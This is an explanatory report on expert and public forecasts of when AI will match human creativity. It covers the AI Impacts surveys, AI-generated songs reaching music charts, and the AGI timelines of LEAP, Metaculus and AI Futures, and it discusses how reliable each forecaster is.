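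### How do the AI Impacts surveys work?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers about specific creative tasks in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the third survey's questions as nearly identical to those in the first two, so the answers can be compared to see how opinion has changed.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the method used with 2,778 researchers in 2023:

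1. Each researcher answers questions about four of 39 tasks, so each task gets around 250 estimates.
2. Half the researchers give the year by which a task has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the chance that it will be feasible by certain dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.
3. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each researcher's three answers.
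4. It averages the curves and reports the year in which the average chance reaches 50%.

Suppose three researchers put the chance of an AI bestseller by 2030 at 85%, 55% and 10%. The average is 50%, so the survey's forecast date is 2030, even though the three disagree widely.

Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, researchers asked for a number of years expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while the answers of those asked for probabilities implied 34 years. AI Impacts gives the two forms of the question equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

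In the surveys, a task is "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory chooses to. A song therefore doesn't have to enter a chart to meet the survey's milestone, as long as a laboratory could make one good enough to chart.

### Which creative tasks arrived early?

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a machine to be able to write a bestseller by 2049. In the 2023 survey, according to IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024), researchers expected a bestseller in about seven years and a song that could pass as a particular artist's in about four. The table compares the forecasts from both surveys with the state of each task in November 2026.

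| Task | 2016 round | 2023 round | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce a song that listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist | About 2027 | About 2027 | Probably feasible, though most evidence concerns AI songs in general |
| Write a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times bestseller list | 2049 | About 2030 | Undecided, because the blind tests of fiction used short texts |
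| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | About 2060 | About 2045 | Feasible |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems | Not asked | About 2050 | A person and a machine have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean accepts |

The forecast for the song hardly changed in seven years and looks fairly accurate. Music Times' *How AI-Generated Songs Are Changing the Music Landscape and Challenging Musicians* (2026) reports a November 2025 survey by Deezer and Ipsos in which 97% of listeners couldn't distinguish fully AI-generated music from human music. The AI Impacts task is harder, because experienced listeners know what a particular singer sounds like.

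The predicted date for the bestseller moved nineteen years closer between the two rounds. ChatGPT came out between them, and its fluent writing may have persuaded many researchers that a novel would come sooner than they had thought. The task could still be much harder than they now expect.

Mathematics was the biggest surprise. By 2023, the researchers had brought forward the date they expected a machine to prove publishable theorems by about fifteen years, but it was still nearly two decades too late. They expected a machine to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home five years before it could prove such a theorem.

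The result for the Millennium problem is less certain, because a strict reading of the question might require a machine to solve the problem without Alpöge's guidance. The milestone for publishable theorems doesn't depend on that case, because OpenAI's models had proved several other important results by October.

If researchers are well calibrated and give each of many tasks a 50% chance of arriving by a certain year, about half the tasks should arrive before their year, so an early arrival doesn't by itself make a forecast bad. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If their answers about theorems were spread out in a similar way, they gave something like a one in ten chance to what had happened by 2026. Forecasters should expect some surprises of that size.

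Four tasks are too few to measure calibration, particularly because they aren't independent. A better method of training language models could make the novel, the theorem and the song all happen sooner, so if several come earlier than forecast, that may reflect a single forecasting mistake.

Overall, forecasts for individual tasks changed less between rounds than these examples suggest. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average date moved one year earlier. Since a year had also passed, the average wait fell by about two years. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do everything, changed much more. It moved thirteen years earlier over the same period and another five years earlier in the 2024 round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

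AI Impacts ran the 2024 round of its survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio reports that about 10% of the researchers invited responded, and that the sample probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. The survey was out of date on mathematics when it was published, because respondents had answered before any of the proofs of 2026.

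### How high have AI songs climbed?

The researchers surveyed in 2016 also expected that by around 2027 a machine would be able to compose a complete song good enough to reach the US Top 40. Several AI songs have since entered charts, but some charts require far more listeners than others.

| Song and act | Highest reported position | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| "Walk My Walk", Breaking Rust | No. 1 on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales, 2025 | Unclear |
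| "Let Go, Let God", Xania Monet | No. 21 on Billboard's Hot Gospel Songs, 2025 | Telisha Jones wrote the lyrics |
| "Celebrate Me", IngaRose | No. 1 on the US and global iTunes charts, April 2026 | A person wrote the lyrics, according to the act's account |
| "Like a Prayer", Josh Fawaz | No. 2 on an Australian chart for local singles, May 2026 | A cover of Madonna's song, with AI-generated vocals and drums |
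| "Rubberz", Fenix Flexin | No. 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, by early August 2026 | Disputed |

Breaking Rust's No. 1 song was less impressive than it sounds. It led a chart of paid downloads in one genre, and ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026) says about a thousand sales are enough to appear on that chart. TRT World's *AI-generated country song tops US digital sales chart* notes that the credits name a songwriter otherwise known only from another AI project.

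"Celebrate Me" also topped a sales chart, according to Pulse Nigeria's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart* (2026). Афиша Daily's *ИИ-песня заняла первое место в чарте iTunes* reports that TikTok users had put the song in nearly 300,000 videos and often praised its lyrics. If a person did write those lyrics, the part that listeners liked was not entirely the machine's work.

Some chart positions may also reflect fake listeners. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on AI and the creative economy, describes an AI track that reached No. 1 on Billboard's Afrobeats chart in May 2026 with an unusual share of its plays from automated streaming. The essay argues that AI acts chart and make money but don't become stars, because public interest fades within weeks. Most human acts with one hit don't become stars either, so a hit is a low standard for eminent creativity.

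"Rubberz" is the strongest case because it charted on the Hot 100, which combines streaming, radio and sales across all genres. Listeners suspected AI from the start, but the rapper Fenix Flexin denied using it. For *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026), Stereogum ran the song through a detector made by Treblo, the company whose music generator Flexin was accused of using. The result was "Very likely Treblo", and the company puts the detector's false-positive rate below one in 10,000.

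If that rate is right, fewer than one in a hundred charts of 100 songs made without Treblo would contain a false alarm, so the result is strong evidence that the software made at least some of the sound. It doesn't show who wrote the tune or the words. In *How San Francisco gave ‘Rubberz’ its bounce*, Treblo's co-founder told Gazetteer SF that the service had probably generated the whole track, but his company benefits from the publicity.

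Complex's *Fenix Flexin Does U-Turn, Says He Did Use AI* reports that Flexin later accepted that AI was involved. But he said it had nothing to do with the recording process, and XXL's *Fenix Flexin Insists He Never Denied Using AI to Create ‘Rubberz’* quotes him calling the technology "a tool". His account and the co-founder's can't both be right. By the week of that comment, the song had slipped to No. 66.

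No. 58 is eighteen places short of the Top 40. The survey's date for this task is still a year away, and the forecast is about what a machine could do, so it looks close to right even if no AI song gets any higher.

### Does reaching the chart mean that a song was good enough?

Whether a song reaches the Top 40 can depend on its label, its singer or luck as well as its quality. An experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) shows how much luck matters. They let more than 14,000 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some people saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were split into eight groups and could also see how often their own group had downloaded each song.

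The groups produced different hits. One song finished first in one group and 40th in another. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no download counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. The success of "Rubberz" therefore suggests it was not among the worst songs on offer, but is weak evidence that it was better than thousands of songs that never charted.

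Book sales also depend on the author's name. In 2013, J. K. Rowling published a detective novel, *The Cuckoo's Calling*, under the name Robert Galbraith. It got good reviews but sold modestly until a newspaper revealed the real author, after which the same text quickly became a bestseller. A machine's manuscript might become a bestseller under a famous novelist's name, whatever its quality, while a better one could sell poorly if it were labelled as machine-written.

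The significance of a few AI hits also depends on how many songs were generated. According to a company pitch deck cited by Music Times, the music generator Suno alone makes 7 million songs a day, or about 2.6 billion a year. Even if 100 of a year's songs reached a chart, that would be one in 26 million. People decide which songs to release and listeners decide which to share, so the public is filtering a very large number of attempts. A few hits show that machines can occasionally produce one, but not that they can do so on request.

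The charts are also changing their rules. The Mint opinion piece *Billboard has excluded human performers from its music charts before* criticises Billboard for allowing AI acts on its charts when it has excluded human performers. In 2019, for example, Billboard removed Lil Nas X's "Old Town Road" from its main country chart because it didn't consider the song country enough.

On 29 July 2026, the three largest record companies and several smaller ones proposed stricter rules for allowing music made with AI onto the charts. Music Business Worldwide's *IFPI rolls out labels’ AI chart-eligibility rules across its global network* lists the main conditions. Any AI service used must be authorised and lawful, people must have made a substantial part of the recording, and there must be no sign of manipulated streams. IFPI, the industry's global association, has applied these rules to the charts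 it runs, including those for the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

Australia followed with its chart of 31 August. My Modern Met's *Australia Bans Fully AI-Generated Music From Its Official Song Charts* (2026) reports that a song is ineligible if AI created all or most of its main elements, such as the lead vocals. The chart's organisers will judge songs case by case, so Fawaz's cover may still qualify. Billboard had not commented on the proposal by 30 July, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Record labels propose a new set of guidelines* (2026).

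These rules make charts less useful for scoring forecasts. If Billboard adopted them, a forecast that an AI song would reach the Top 40 could fail even if machines wrote better songs than most people. Musicians would also have another reason to hide their use of AI, so an AI song could reach No. 1 without anyone knowing that the forecast had come true. Forecasts about blind comparisons would avoid both problems.

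### Where do forecasters go wrong?

Simon and Newell assumed that a program that could do the easy version of a task would soon do the hard one. Hofstadter and Hut assumed that a task that is very demanding for people must be just as demanding for a machine. Machines turned out not to need general intelligence to play chess or Go, or to imitate Chopin.

The surveyed researchers seem to have made the second mistake about mathematics. Proving a theorem takes a person years of training, but a machine can check its attempts automatically. The researchers may also have overrated work like their own. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some of them to name one of the last occupations that machines would take over. They named computing and mathematical jobs 91 times, and jobs in the arts, design, entertainment, sport and media 39 times. Some of this gap is because people more easily think of jobs they know.

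The forecast for songs was about right even though no program can reliably tell a good song from a bad one, so automatic checking doesn't explain everything. Listeners will accept a song in a familiar style, and there are millions of recordings to imitate. Progress has been slower on tasks with neither a reliable check nor a large supply of similar examples. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected machines to be able to research and write a high-quality paper on machine learning in about 19 years. Both papers that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues were rejected.

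*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their own field. That could make the forecasts too early, but the same kind of sample gave dates for mathematics that were far too late. Adding or subtracting a few years is therefore not enough to correct the surveys.

The twenty-year horizon is itself a reason for some suspicion. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) collected 95 past predictions of when AI would match general human ability and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. That is soon enough to matter, but too far away for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon. People made such predictions in every decade from the 1950s on, and the ones whose dates had passed were wrong. The claim that AI will outpace human creativity by 2046 has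 the same form, although its supporters can point to machine proofs and songs that earlier forecasters could only imagine.

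## What do current forecasts say about the next twenty years?

Hardly anyone has asked forecasters when machines will match human creativity in general. The AI Impacts surveys cover single achievements, such as writing a bestselling novel, and most other forecasts concern machines that can do all or nearly all human work. Those broader forecasts are still relevant, because machines that did every task better than human workers would also be better novelists, designers and scientists. The chance that machines match people at creative work by 2046 is therefore at least as high as the chance that they match people at everything. It could be much higher, since a machine might write good novels without being able to nurse patients.

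This reasoning fails if a machine can meet the definition of general ability while people remain better at creative work. For example, a machine could do most of a designer's tasks better than the designer and still lack the original ideas. These definitions also do not cover the variety of ideas that people produce together.

### How can two similar questions give dates 56 years apart?

In AI Impacts' latest survey round, from December 2024, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. The term means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio reports that the date was 2061 in the 2016 round, so the expected wait has fallen from 45 years to 18.

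When AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks, the 50% date was 2098. The 2023 round defined full automation of labor as the point when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If the definitions are taken literally, the date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks.

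According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and in how the questions were asked may explain part of it. The gap appears in the raw answers, so the later calculations didn't create it. When some researchers estimated the chance of each event within twenty years in 2023, the median answer was 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations.

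The word "task" may make people think of short pieces of work that machines already do, such as fixing a bug, while "occupation" suggests a whole career. Before answering the occupation question, respondents also thought about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. If this explains the gap, the later date may be the better guide to eminent creativity, because a scientist's job includes deciding what to study.

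When the estimated chance of an event rises slowly from year to year, small differences of opinion can greatly change the year in which it reaches 50%. Suppose the average estimate rises by half a percentage point a year. If a different wording of the question lowers that average by 10 points, it reaches 50% twenty years later.

Researchers are also polarised about whether machines will take over every occupation. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster who put the probability near 0% and another who put it near 100%. If 45% of a group are sure that it will have happened by 2100 and the rest are sure that it won't have, the average probability is 45%. The average can't reach 50% until a date by which some of the doubters also expect it to have happened, which may be centuries later.

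Adamczewski combines the 2023 answers to the two questions into a single estimate, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of researchers' estimates ranged from 1% to 60%. That range is more useful for judging the 2046 claim than either of the 50% dates, because it shows how little the researchers agree.

### What does the LEAP panel expect?

The LEAP panel of April and May 2026 answered a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forecasting Research defines this as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

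- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same article sets a higher standard of skill, describing AGI as outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Under the main definition, people could stay ahead at the remaining 10% of tasks, which might include a novelist's most original work, and the best people in a field could stay ahead at everything.

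Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming that it happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

To estimate the chance by 2046, draw a straight line between the 2039 and 2050 figures. The year 2046 is seven of the eleven years along it:

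25% + (7 ÷ 11) × 25% ≈ 41%

The 41% figure assumes that the panel agrees before 2100. The chance of that is put at 80%, so the overall chance is 0.80 × 41%, or about one in three. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, but their median year was 2047, so the same method gives a little under 40%.

These are only rough figures. The expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other, so multiplying the medians can give a result that few experts would accept. Three imaginary experts show the problem:

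| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2046, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 40% | 41% | 16% |
| Median | 80% | 41% | 16% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 33%, but the median expert's overall chance is 16%. With other answers, the error could go the other way.

The panelists were also forecasting when they would agree, not what machines will be able to do. They might argue for years about whether a system counts as AGI, or agree too soon. *Introducing LEAP* describes a mistake over a similar distinction in an earlier LEAP report. The average expert had estimated that 23% of panelists would say that AI in 2030 most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress, but the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. These are different because an expert could expect 23% of the panel to choose that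 scenario and still be certain that those panelists would be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, later corrected the wording.

### Why are Metaculus's dates earlier?

Metaculus is a website where members of the public submit forecasts. On 26 July 2026, the median forecasts on its list of AGI questions were October 2032 for the first general AI system and 23 August 2028 for a "weakly general" one.

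Both dates had moved later during the previous year. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of July 2032. The date for the weaker system moved much further. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a date of 2 May 2027 in a July 2025 copy and 11 April 2028 in a later copy stored by Longterm Wiki. So despite a year of fast progress, these forecasters didn't become more optimistic about every milestone.

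According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question, the general system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges can use text, images and audio to try to tell the machine from a person. It must also assemble a model car and score well on set tests of knowledge and programming. None of these criteria requires an original idea, and a machine that wrote a great novel could still fail to meet them.

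The table gives the chance that each forecast implies for the end of 2046.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Implied chance by the end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 round | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Over 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 round | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Under 20% |
| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | About 33% |
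| Metaculus, August 2025 | One system passes the set tests | Over 75% |

The Metaculus figure is over 75% because forecasters put only a quarter of their probability after December 2041. Much of the disagreement in the table probably comes from differences between the questions, since AI Impacts drew both its figures from surveys of the same kind of researcher, and the least demanding definition has the highest probability.

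### Why do some people expect it within a few years?

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will take over AI research, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which this happens in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the group's latest forecasts. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

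Their argument is relevant to creativity because it depends on what they call research taste. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, explains that companies still need human researchers because people have better ideas and taste than machines. If machines overtook the best researchers in these respects, they would have surpassed people in at least one kind of professional creativity.

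The new dates rest mainly on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress is roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. If the pace would have risen to only 1.2 times its old level without AI, AI is multiplying it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues extended several recent trends from there, including the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs. Their simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

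These methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since several of them use Anthropic's own figures. The group also ran its existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. But a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of the model. When something so unlikely happens, the model may be wrong, and then the few simulations that match may not be a good guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

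Mowshowitz agrees that forecast dates should move earlier but gives a superhuman researcher in 2027 a probability of less than 50%. Assuming no effort to slow development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028 and claims to be "making strong progress", The Indian Express reports. That date is the company's goal rather than a forecast of what it will probably achieve.

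*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) repeats the inventor Ray Kurzweil's long-standing forecasts that AI will reach the human level by 2029 and that people will have merged with it by 2045. He argues mainly from the exponential growth in computing power per dollar, but ability doesn't rise in proportion to computing power. If people did merge with AI by 2045, there might also be few unaided humans left to compare with it in 2046.

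### Why do others expect it to take longer?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks making language models larger won't bring them to human-level intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argues that a machine needs a model of the world to predict the results of its actions and plan ahead. Zahavy makes a similar argument about Einstein. LeCun objects to only one design, so even if he is right, human-level machines could be delayed and still arrive by 2046.

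The psychologist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training and need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. The recent mathematical proofs partly fit his view, because Lean checks them using explicit rules. But a language model had to find the proofs, including some that mathematicians had sought for decades without success.

Marcus called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which summarises a Guardian article from January 2026. In the same article, the risk specialist Malcolm Murray says many people had pushed back their forecasts in the previous year after seeing how uneven AI's performance was. He also expects real-world inertia to delay complete social change. This delay matters less for creativity, since a machine can write an original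 story before any publisher changes its working practices.

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that making language models more accurate is expensive because extra computation improves them so little. If a model's prediction error falls in proportion to computation raised to the power of −0.05, halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. Even if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, a millionfold increase would take six years, and growth could slow when companies can no longer afford it. However, a small fall in prediction error can bring a large gain in ability, which weakens Ord's argument.

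For each view, the table gives an observation that would count against it.

| View | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI Futures: a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | At the end of 2028, with no deliberate slowdown, AI companies still need people to choose their experiments |
| OpenAI: an automated researcher by March 2028 | After that date, expert reviewers still reject most of the research its system does alone |
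| Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029 | At the end of 2029, machines still fail at ordinary intellectual work that most adults can do |
| LeCun: language models are not enough | A system trained mainly on text can plan and act in unfamiliar physical surroundings as well as a person |
| Marcus: neural networks need explicit rules | A neural network reliably solves unfamiliar kinds of problem without such rules or an outside checker |
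| Ord: progress gets too expensive | Ability keeps rising at the same rate for years after spending on computing levels off |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on AI companies to slow down, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If they do slow down, the AI Futures forecast may never get a fair test, because a missed date in 2027 won't show that it was wrong.

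### How reliable are the forecasters?

AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses to take its latest survey, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. Because only about a tenth replied, the result could be far from what researchers in general believe. For example, if those who replied gave an average chance of 50% by 2042 and the other nine-tenths would have said 30%, the average for everyone would be 32%.

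An older survey shows how the mix of people who reply can affect a forecast. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence had the highest response rate, at 65%, compared with 29% for the most-cited AI researchers. The conference attendees also expected machines to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person sooner, with a median of 2040 rather than 2050. They made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who replied, and the median for the whole survey was also 2040.

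Many of the forecasters also have something to gain. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR examined its data. A company that seems close to a breakthrough may attract investors. LeCun, a sceptic, has founded a company to develop an alternative to language models. The AI Futures Project is campaigning for a slowdown, and early dates make its case more urgent. These interests are a reason to prefer evidence that outsiders can check, though they don't make the forecasters' arguments wrong.

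The evidence behind the November forecasts is hard to check and depends on how METR analysed it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.4, the pace without AI would be 1.08, and AI would be multiplying it by only about 1.3. That is at the top of the range the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz.

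The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times in a year. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model, largely because the group expected less of a speed-up from AI before that point. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight change. METR then found the kind of speed-up that the group had stopped expecting, and Eli Lifland moved his median for a superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

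Some of the changes to the forecast came from judgement. In April, Kokotajlo decided that full automation of coding would require an 80% time horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time) of one year instead of three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that decision alone brings the date forward by about six months. The August update acknowledges that nobody knows what horizon would be long enough, or whether any would be.

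Expert panels have made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress on benchmarks. When the LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so 84% of the expected rise had happened in under three weeks.

Whether the panel's AGI dates are also too late depends on whether better benchmark scores bring AGI closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that someone who doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI to take decades. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away.

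The same doubt is stronger for creativity because few benchmarks measure originality. A forecaster who was far too cautious about time horizons could still be right that machines will take decades to write novels as original as the best human ones.
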